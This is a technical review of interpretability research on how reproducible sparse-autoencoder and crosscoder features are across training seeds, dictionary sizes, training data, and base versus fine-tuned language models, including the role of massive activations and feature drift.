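The study traces the failure to massive activations, which are extremely large values that a language model produces in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Later layers attend heavily to these tokens almost regardless of their content. The large values make the activations vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component, which accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the ten models.

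A TopK dictionary can rebuild this component in infinitely many ways. Call its direction v, a vector of length 1, and suppose an activation contains the signal av. One feature that points along v with strength a rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that lean away from v on opposite sides:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v, and θ is any angle between 0° and 90°. If both features have strength a/(2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and their parts along v add up to av. TopK limits only how many features are active, so when k is at least 2, it doesn't favour one solution over another.

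A dictionary trained from another seed may use a different direction u′, perpendicular to both u and v. The cosine between a feature of the first pair and a feature of the second is then cos²θ. At θ = 60° this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7, so neither feature counts as shared even though both dictionaries reconstruct the signal perfectly.

The cancellation also inflates the features' importance. If a researcher ablates d₊, half of the signal along v disappears and nothing cancels the part of d₋ that points along u. The squared error becomes

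a² / (4 cos²θ)

At 60° this error equals a², the same as losing the whole signal. At 75° it is 3.7a², so ablating one feature causes more error than ablating both.

In real dictionaries, dozens of features together do what this pair does. The study calls them tiles and identifies them by the squared cosine between their decoder direction and the principal component. Most features have a squared cosine below 0.01, and they recur at the normal rate. Tiles have a squared cosine of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and only 0–2.6% of them recur. A few dictionaries also contain one or two features above 0.6, nearly parallel to the component, and these recur in every run.

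Each model has only 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its features, but they make up nearly all of the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, features with squared cosines between 0.01 and 0.3 make up about 94% of the top 50.

To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, the study removed only the part of each top-50 feature at right angles to the principal component. This left the dictionary's reconstruction of the component intact. In GPT-2, it still produced 97.5% of the loss increase caused by removing the features entirely. Across nine models the figure ranged from 71% to 107%. (It can exceed 100% because the effects of removing the two parts needn't add up.)

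### Removing the dominant direction reverses the result

If tiles cause the problem, it shouldn't occur in a dictionary that doesn't have to reconstruct the principal component. To test this, the study subtracted the component from the activations, trained new dictionaries on the remainder, and added the component back before passing the reconstruction to the network.

| | Variance along the component (%) | Top 50 shared, standard (%) | Top 50 shared, component removed (%) | All features shared, component removed (%) |
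|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 58.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 61.1 |
| Pythia 160M | 93.4 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 60.6 |

In the affected models, the sharing rate of the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In every model, the ten most important features now recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary. The whole dictionary's rate changed much less, so the main effect was on which features ranked highest.

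A simpler fix supports this reading. The study kept the original dictionaries and excluded every feature with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more from the ranking. This removed less than 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. The reproducible features were already in the dictionaries, ranked below the tiles. Individually, they matter less than the tiles seemed to. In GPT-2, ablating one of the new top 50 raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the old top 50.

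The new top features are also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. The study chose five features from each top 50 and used them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Features from the original ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. With the tiles excluded, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%.

The sharing rate also depends on the type of autoencoder. The two leaning features need a total strength of a/cos θ, while a single aligned feature needs only a. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the aligned feature, but TopK has no such penalty. Adding a small penalty to GPT-2's TopK dictionaries raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by no more than 1%. Conventional autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had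 top-50 rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

The problem also varies by layer. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the principal component accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. Leaving out the first token helps in some models but not others. It reduces the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%.

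Crosscoders have the same weakness. In the study, crosscoders were trained on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, and only 3–4% of their top 50 features recurred across seeds. Removing the component from both inputs raised this to 83–93%. A crosscoder that compares a base model with its fine-tuned version could therefore give high ranks to features that wouldn't recur if the crosscoder were retrained.

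### Predicting recurrence from one dictionary

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single run which features will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested six statistics as predictors of this on a middle layer of Pythia 70M. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features at each of three values of k (64, 128 and 256). They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded features that matched in only one and those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

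They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell stable features from unstable ones. With k at 64 and a billion training tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869 using all six statistics.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
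| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Neighbor crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues averaged mean activation and reconstruction contribution only over the tokens on which a feature fires. These two statistics measure how strong a feature is when active, so a rare feature can score highly on both. Reconstruction contribution predicts well on its own but adds almost nothing to the other five statistics, presumably because it overlaps with them. None of the six statistics measures a feature's effect on the network's loss.

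Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave a dictionary more freedom in where to place its directions. One possible explanation is trivial, namely that a crowded region will always contain some direction close enough to count as a match, whether or not it is the same feature.

Two controls give evidence against this. First, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the second dictionary, which kept its crowded and empty regions but destroyed any correspondence with the first. No pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the closest pairs as stable instead. Crowding then predicted the labels no better than chance (0.501). Second, they checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the second-closest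 direction. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

The classifier also works on other models. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own labels (0.852 and 0.831). On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, against 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic to its typical range in GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M and so outweighed the other statistics.

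At k = 256, only 3.4% of features were stable, compared with 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128. Many features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Lowering the matching threshold didn't raise stability to the levels seen at smaller k. The six statistics also predicted stability less well, with an AUROC of 0.708. Lim and colleagues ruled out several explanations without finding the cause. One possibility is that 256 active features in a 512-dimensional space are hardly sparse, which leaves many equally good ways to reconstruct each activation.

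It isn't clear how these results apply to the very top of a ranking. Lim and colleagues kept the first token of each text, where activations are about 9 times their typical length in Pythia 70M and 34 times in GPT-2, so their dictionaries could contain tiles. A few dozen tiles among thousands of features would barely affect the AUROC of 0.80 for reconstruction contribution, but they could make up most of the top 50 features ranked by that measure. Every run also used the training data in the same order, which probably made features easier to match.

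### What unstable features have in common

With only three dictionaries, a feature either matches or it doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 on the same layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate a probability for each feature:

pᵢ = (number of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a match) / 95

On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the dictionaries, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. About half recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

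Stable features fired more often than unstable ones, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable ones four times as large to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much more.

This can be reconciled with the finding that GPT-2's most important features are the least reproducible, because Gerasimov and colleagues sampled at random from each group, while the other study looked only at the top 50 features. A few dozen tiles would make up a small part of the roughly 1,600 unstable features, most of which have little effect. Removing many features together also isn't the same as removing one, since removing a tile does the most damage when its partners remain.

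Unstable features may not be just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their effective dimension was about 60% of the space, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted for most of the variation among those in another. The dictionaries therefore appear to cover the same region with different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic example to show how this could happen. They built a 32-dimensional space with 80 features in general positions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. New dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. This is because a dictionary can describe points in a plane using many different sets of directions.

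The evidence from real networks is weaker than the synthetic example suggests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared the spans of GPT-2 features that lean towards the principal component and found an overlap of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these spans were so large that random subspaces of the same size would have scored 0.59. The Qwen result is more convincing because the spans were much smaller and their overlap was 0.36, against 0.04 by chance.

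### Changing the dictionary's size or training data

Dictionaries for two fine-tuned models may differ in more than their seed. If their sizes differ, some features should still recur, according to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of true features, only a few of which are active at once. A dictionary with room for only m features should then learn the most prevalent ones, meaning those active on the most inputs. Under further assumptions, they prove that a sufficiently well-trained dictionary recovers feature i if

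pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer features, so T(m) shrinks and more features meet the condition.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, and more prevalent features were more likely to have one. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features, because the extra features in a large dictionary are mostly rare, and rare features recur less.

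Prevalence predicts whether a feature reappears better in this theory than frequency did for Lim and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that the proof assumes all features have similar ranges of strength when active, so a more frequent feature also contributes more to the reconstruction. In a language model, a feature can be frequent but weak.

Changing the text used to train the dictionary had a larger effect. Only 26–59% of features matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text for the same network. Features that appeared often in both collections were more likely to match. If a researcher trains A's dictionary on code and B's on contracts, some of A's features will therefore be missing from B's dictionary whether or not fine-tuning changed anything.

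The amount of data matters too, and standard tests of quality may not reveal it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, the smaller runs came close to the reference on reconstruction and several other tests. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, however, few of their features matched it:

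| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK (%) | Shared with the reference, ReLU with sparsity penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for two-thirds of the BatchTopK features, but few of these partners were close matches. In the ReLU dictionary, one feature for the word "average" had a partner that fired on mathematical formatting. These comparisons varied the amount of data, so they don't measure the effect of the seed alone.

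### When a match has a different effect

All of these sharing rates may be too high, because they compare features by direction rather than by what the features do, and many matches failed Li's ablation test on image networks. Matched features still passed far more often than chance. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

Of the 640 features that Li sampled in each of three settings, 50, 211 and 368 reproduced their effect in all four dictionaries trained with other seeds. These features usually accounted for more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size did, although the advantage depended on the setting. In nine of the ten dictionaries from the first two settings, they accounted for more variance than any of the 200 random sets. Contribution to reconstruction is therefore associated with recurrence even under this stricter criterion.

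Li's results also limit how useful a shared subspace can be. If two dictionaries divide the same subspace differently, a combination of features from one might reproduce the effect of a single feature from the other. Li checked this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary to each original feature. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs without a close match, and the weighted sum passed the test for at most 11 of them. Directions that span the same subspace don't help much if the features fire on different inputs. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found the shared subspaces in language models, which Li didn't test.

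### Which measures predict recurrence

The loss increase under ablation is the best-supported measure for the top of a ranking, provided that tiles are kept out of it. This can be done by removing the principal component, excluding features that align with it, or training with a penalty on total strength. Without one of these steps, some of the least reproducible features rank near the top in any TopK dictionary where the component dominates.

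Other importance measures are less dependable even after the correction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also ranked features by gradient attribution, using the absolute value of the estimated effect on each token. With the component removed, the top 50 features by this measure recurred at 83.5% in GPT-2, compared with 44% for the dictionary as a whole. In Gemma 2 9B, they recurred at only 46.5%, compared with 61% for the dictionary as a whole. The top 50 by ablation in the same Gemma dictionaries recurred at 94.5%.

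Across a whole dictionary at moderate sparsity, how crowded a feature's neighborhood is and how strongly the feature fires when active are good predictors of its stability, at least in small language models. How often it fires is a much weaker predictor, and in GPT-2 small it did no better than chance (0.49).

Almost no one has directly tested whether more general features recur more often. The closest evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared how many different tokens each feature responds to. Breadth alone didn't separate stable features from unstable ones. The unstable features ranged from punctuation and formatting triggers to word fragments, while the stable ones ranged from single words to concepts that can be expressed in many different words. None of these studies measured whether features that affect the loss on many tasks recur more often than features that affect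 it on one.

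## From a base model to its fine-tuned version

An importance score can predict which features survive fine-tuning only if some survive and others don't, and nearly all seem to survive one round of it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Of the 1 million features in their joint dictionary, only 4,000 to 5,000 appeared to belong to the base model alone, a survival rate of about 99.5%.

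At that rate, comparing the 50 most important features with the rest is almost useless. Fifty features chosen at random would all survive 78% of the time, so the survival of the top 50 would be weak evidence that importance predicts survival. A researcher would have to start from the few features that disappeared and check whether they were unimportant.

The survival rate also depends on how researchers decide that a feature has survived. They can apply the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model or train a joint dictionary on both models, and the two methods can give different results for the same feature.

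### Applying the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model

Researchers first tried the frozen-dictionary approach in 2024 on chat models, which are base models fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. Dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost as well on the chat versions. When the reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations, its loss was close to the loss with a dictionary trained on the chat model. The base dictionary for Gemma v1 2B failed on the chat version, and fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

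A follow-up course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested narrower kinds of fine-tuning and tracked individual features. It used Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and the chat version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned again on Python code, which put that model two steps from its base. The project looked at one layer of each model, using 256,000 tokens of the text the dictionary was trained on.

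| | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, base | Gemma v1 2B, chat then Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the base model's activations | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Active features per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Loss increase caused by the dictionary | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |

A negative share of variance means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. As in the 2024 tests, the last two rows exclude the less than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, because the dictionaries reconstruct these activations very badly in the other model.

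To see whether individual features survived fine-tuning, the project sampled 1,000 from each dictionary and correlated each feature's strength in the base model with its strength in the fine-tuned model, token by token. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Firing rates were also more stable in Mistral, where their logarithms before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.47 in Gemma.

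Even in Gemma, about 10% of the sampled features had a correlation above 0.8. Some features may therefore survive even when the dictionary as a whole no longer works, although, according to the project, this could be noise. The rarest features in the sample fire on only two or three of the 256,000 tokens, so a single token could determine whether such a feature appears to survive.

Gemma is the more useful case for testing a predictor, because its features vary widely in how well they persist. But the project didn't check whether the surviving 10% were more important or more frequent than the others. It also used general text for both models, and features related to mathematics or Python may have changed more on mathematical text or Python code.

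### The same features, firing at different times

A larger study supports the finding that base dictionaries usually transfer, but explains it differently. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions, at three layers each. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The TopK dictionaries had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, and were trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

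In the base model, switching from web text to conversations raised the dictionary's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the change of text reduced the dictionary's accuracy more than fine-tuning did. Base dictionaries did about 9% worse on chat models than dictionaries trained directly on those models. On the Qwen models they lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

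One explanation for these results is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated two ratios on these tokens. The first is

ER = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

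which compares the base dictionary's reconstruction error with the distance between the two models' activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The second ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, this means that only about 18 to 67 of them were the same.

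Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. On their account, fine-tuning mostly keeps the existing features but changes when and how strongly they fire.

The evidence that firing patterns change is stronger than the evidence that no new features appear. The base dictionary may lack some directions, since the reconstruction error is 30–70% of the distance between the models, although some of that error would exist without fine-tuning. The overlap between active features also needs a baseline, because a TopK dictionary always keeps the 100 strongest features, and even a small change in the activations can replace some of those near the cut-off. Both ratios cover only the tokens that changed most, and neither measures how many individual features survived.

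Feature drift makes it unclear what counts as the same feature in two models. Suppose a feature in a base model fires on apologies. After chat training, its direction is unchanged, but it also fires on requests the model is about to decline. A researcher comparing directions would say the feature survived, while one comparing activations across tokens might say it didn't. Its importance may also have changed. In Gemma 2 2B, only 5 of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests were the same before and after chat training.

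Models fine-tuned to reason step by step also seem to reuse existing features. According to Galichin and colleagues, Ward and colleagues found in 2025 that a direction linked to backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, was already present in the base model. Reasoning training then amplified it. If the base model rarely backtracks, this feature would have ranked low in importance there, even though it persisted through fine-tuning and became important later.

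### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder avoids treating the base model's dictionary as the standard, because it learns one set of features from both models. With A as the base model and B as its fine-tuned version, the strength of feature i on each token is

fᵢ = ReLU(vᵢᴬ·hᴬ + vᵢᴮ·hᴮ + bᵢ)

The vectors vᵢᴬ and vᵢᴮ are the feature's encoder directions in the two models. This one strength feeds both decoders, and training minimises

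‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The last term is the usual sparsity (L1) penalty, applied to both decoders. After training, the features fall into three classes based on the decoder-norm ratio qᵢ: specific to the base model (near 0), specific to the fine-tuned model (near 1) and shared (around 0.5).

The classes depend on the penalty adding the two decoder lengths. If a feature has length 1 in one model, giving it length 0.1 in the other raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two decoders as one long vector, the total length would rise from 1 to √1.01, an increase of only 0.005. The penalty would then do little to shrink small decoder lengths to zero. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note that this second penalty doesn't produce model-specific features.

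In Claude 3 Sonnet, the ratios formed three clear groups: features specific to the base model, 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared features, which made up about 99% of the total. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

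*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a later model than Gemma v1 2B. Of 16,384 features, about 60 were specific to the base model and 225 to the chat model.

These counts may partly reflect drift. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, shared by both models, so it can't directly represent a feature that is active in only one model on a given token. If a feature drifts far enough, the crosscoder may represent it as two features, one for each model, even though a frozen dictionary would show that it had survived.

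Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated two models in which the same features fired partly independently. The crosscoder classed the features that seldom fired together as model-specific, in equal numbers for each model. The Claude models they compared also had nearly equal numbers of model-specific features, which would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning had deleted some features and created others. Misclassification of shared features explains the results for Gemma 2 2B less well, since it had almost four times as many chat-specific features as base-specific ones.

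In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a method between these two. They start with a dictionary trained on the base model, then fine-tune the dictionary too. Each feature starts from its base version, so researchers can follow how it changes without matching two separately trained dictionaries.

### Whether frequent features survive less often

Work with crosscoders also seems to link how often a feature fires to whether it persists after fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Features specific to one version fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the version-specific features also fired in unrelated contexts and were hard to interpret.

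If this reflected the models themselves, features that fire more often would be less likely to reappear. That would fit the earlier argument that fine-tuning updates widely active features the most, but it would be the opposite of the pattern in retrained GPT-2 dictionaries, where stable features fired more often than unstable ones.

But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that the cause is probably competition for space in the crosscoder. Suppose that including a feature reduces the reconstruction error in one model by r and adds c to the penalty. A model-specific feature has a net benefit of r − c. A shared feature has both effects in each model, so its net benefit is 2(r − c). When space is short, training therefore favours shared features. A model-specific feature has to fire often to be included, which it can do by combining several unrelated properties.

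They tested this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 300 shared features, 75 specific to each model and a dictionary with room for 4,096, shared and model-specific features fired equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 specific to each model and room for only 1,024, the model-specific ones fired more often. Real crosscoders are much more crowded than either of these, because language models have far more features than any dictionary can hold.

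As a proposed remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be common to both models. They forced each of these features to have the same decoder direction in both models and reduced their sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the normal level, so the features could fire often and account for much of what the models share. Model-specific features then fired about as often as shared features had in the original crosscoder. Most model-specific features also became interpretable, and many concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour.

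A change in the crosscoder's training removed most of the gap, so the gap is poor evidence that frequent features are less likely to survive. Features also compete for space in the dictionary, so rare model-specific ones may be missing from it. If they are, the 99.5% survival rate is too high.

The direction of the gap isn't consistent either. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with a small dense model. They had trained the two separately on the same data. Features specific to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, while features specific to the dense model fired less often.

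### Shared features that look model-specific

The L1 penalty causes a separate error that makes too few features appear to survive fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways a crosscoder can class a feature as specific to the chat model when the base model also has it.

The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature always fires with the same strength and contributes an amount b to the base model's activation. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount t, the error and penalty together are

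(b − t)² + λt

This is smallest at t = b − λ/2, or at t = 0 if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 4, a feature that contributes 10 in the chat model and 1 in the base model is reconstructed at 8 and 0, respectively. The ratio then makes the feature look absent from the base model, although it is present there at a tenth of its strength in the chat model.

The second, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one shared feature with a decoder length of 1 in each model as for two model-specific features of length 1, at 2 per unit of strength. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one specific to each model, whose directions were identical.

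To detect both errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. For a feature that appears specific to the chat model, the test finds the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations. The solution is

β_base = Σₓ fⱼ (dⱼᴮ·hᴬ) / (‖dⱼᴮ‖² Σₓ fⱼ²)

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat. If β_base/β_chat is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, the feature is equally present in both. Computing this ratio on the reconstruction error detects shrinkage, because the base model's error contains any feature that was suppressed. Computing it on the reconstruction detects decoupling. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

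In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty classed 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed this test. Most of the features that a BatchTopK crosscoder classed as chat-specific passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so it doesn't push weak features to zero. Its cap on active features also discourages describing one concept twice. However, BatchTopK may bring back the problem of tiles from the previous section, because it lacks the penalty on total strength that helps prevent them.

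Minder and colleagues also checked whether chat-specific features affect the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific decoder lengths and split them in half. Near the start of a response, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and adding the less specific half closed 6%. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78%.

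A chat model can therefore depend heavily on features that its base model seems to lack. Some of the features with the largest effect on the chat model's first few words might have no match in the base model. But the experiment measured the difference between the two models, and features that both models use constantly could rank higher if the ranking used ordinary loss.

Even the improved crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations. Over full responses, that part accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models as the crosscoder's features did. Minder and colleagues also say they can't tell a new feature from an old one that has started firing at different times.

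I think most of a base model's directions usually survive chat training, though Gemma v1 2B may be an exception. The 99.5% figure is much less certain, because competition for space raises it, the L1 penalty lowers it, and no one has measured the size of either effect.

### Forecasting which features will shift

If most directions survive, it may be more useful to predict which features will fire differently. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this before any fine-tuning. To measure the actual changes, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions and applied the same dictionary before and after. Of the dictionary's 28,672 features, the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change.

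To find out whether these features matter for mathematics, Zhang and colleagues set the most shifted features to zero and gave the model a mathematics test. Its accuracy fell rapidly as they removed more of these features, but stayed high when they removed random ones. Random features are a weak control, because most features in a large dictionary are rarely active on mathematics problems. A better control would have been features that are just as active on mathematics but didn't shift.

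Their forecast relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They gave the original model each problem twice, once alone and once after two worked solutions from the fine-tuning data. They then scored each feature by the average squared change in its strength:

Cᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ [fᵢ(examples, x) − fᵢ(x)]²

Here x is a problem and N is the number of problems. The 100 features with the highest scores included 57 of the 100 that shifted most during fine-tuning. Two random lists of 100 features from this dictionary would share less than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 for a programming dataset and 57 for a health dataset.

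This forecast uses the new training data, so it gives one list if the base model will be fine-tuned for programming and another if it will be fine-tuned for contracts. An importance score calculated on general text gives the same ranking in both cases. The analysis of forgetting described earlier suggests that the new training data is necessary, since how much a feature's vector changes depends on how active the feature is on the new task.

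The forecast may still partly measure importance. A feature that rises from 10 to 11 gets the same score as one that rises from 0 to 1, so strong features can score highly after a small relative change. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of the 57 features they would have found by choosing the strongest features on the same problems, so it's hard to know how much the worked examples add.

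In the study's best-known result, Zhang and colleagues used how strongly the forecast features respond to other subjects, such as engineering and law, to predict how much fine-tuning on mathematics would change the model's scores in those subjects. The correlations between the predicted and actual size of the change, which was usually a drop, were above 0.7. In the main test, however, the subjects were chosen for having the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation.

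These correlations don't show that the method can predict which features will survive. A feature can shift a lot and keep the same direction in the fine-tuned model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a shifted feature usually still represents a similar concept.

The forecast was also much less accurate for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Fewer of the forecast features shifted, and the predicted performance changes correlated poorly with the real ones. The correlation was strong again when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually shifted. Those features were hard to find beforehand, probably because reinforcement learning doesn't train the model on a fixed set of answers that a researcher could put in the prompt.

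## Between fine-tuned variants of the same base

No published study appears to have ranked the features of one fine-tuned variant by importance or generality and then checked which reappear in another variant of the same base. Swift and Psounis leave the universality of important features to future work, and Lim and colleagues didn't try their classifier of stable features on fine-tuned variants. Studies that do involve variants of the same base usually either don't rank the features or don't test the ranking in the other model.

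Comparing two variants with their base model gives bounds on how many of its features they share. If one variant keeps a fraction a of the base model's features and the other keeps a fraction b, the fraction that both keep is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. If each keeps 99.5%, they share at least 99%. If each keeps 60%, they could share anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on whether they lose the same features. These comparisons can't show whether a feature that one variant gained during fine-tuning also appeared in the other.

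### Two variants with separate dictionaries

Horn and Elliott (2024) came closest to the design in the question in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, which appeared at a workshop in 2025. They trained a one-layer language model on about 336 million tokens, split equally between English text and Python code. They then fine-tuned one copy on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and another on Lua code. They merged the two variants by interpolating between their weights, choosing the point at which the merged model was equally accurate on stories and on Lua. The merged model was about 20% less accurate than each variant in that variant's own domain, and about 20% more accurate than the base.

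Each of the four models had its own dictionary of 16,384 features, trained with a sparsity penalty on 15 million tokens. Horn and Elliott matched features by activity rather than direction. They ran pairs of models on 3 million tokens and counted a feature as persisting if its activity correlated above 0.8 with that of some feature in the other model. They chose this threshold by manually inspecting matches.

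Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, persisted into at least one of the two variants, so no more than that persisted into both. In the merged model, 1,210 features had a match in one of the variants. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning, so features that only one variant had learned could survive the merge.

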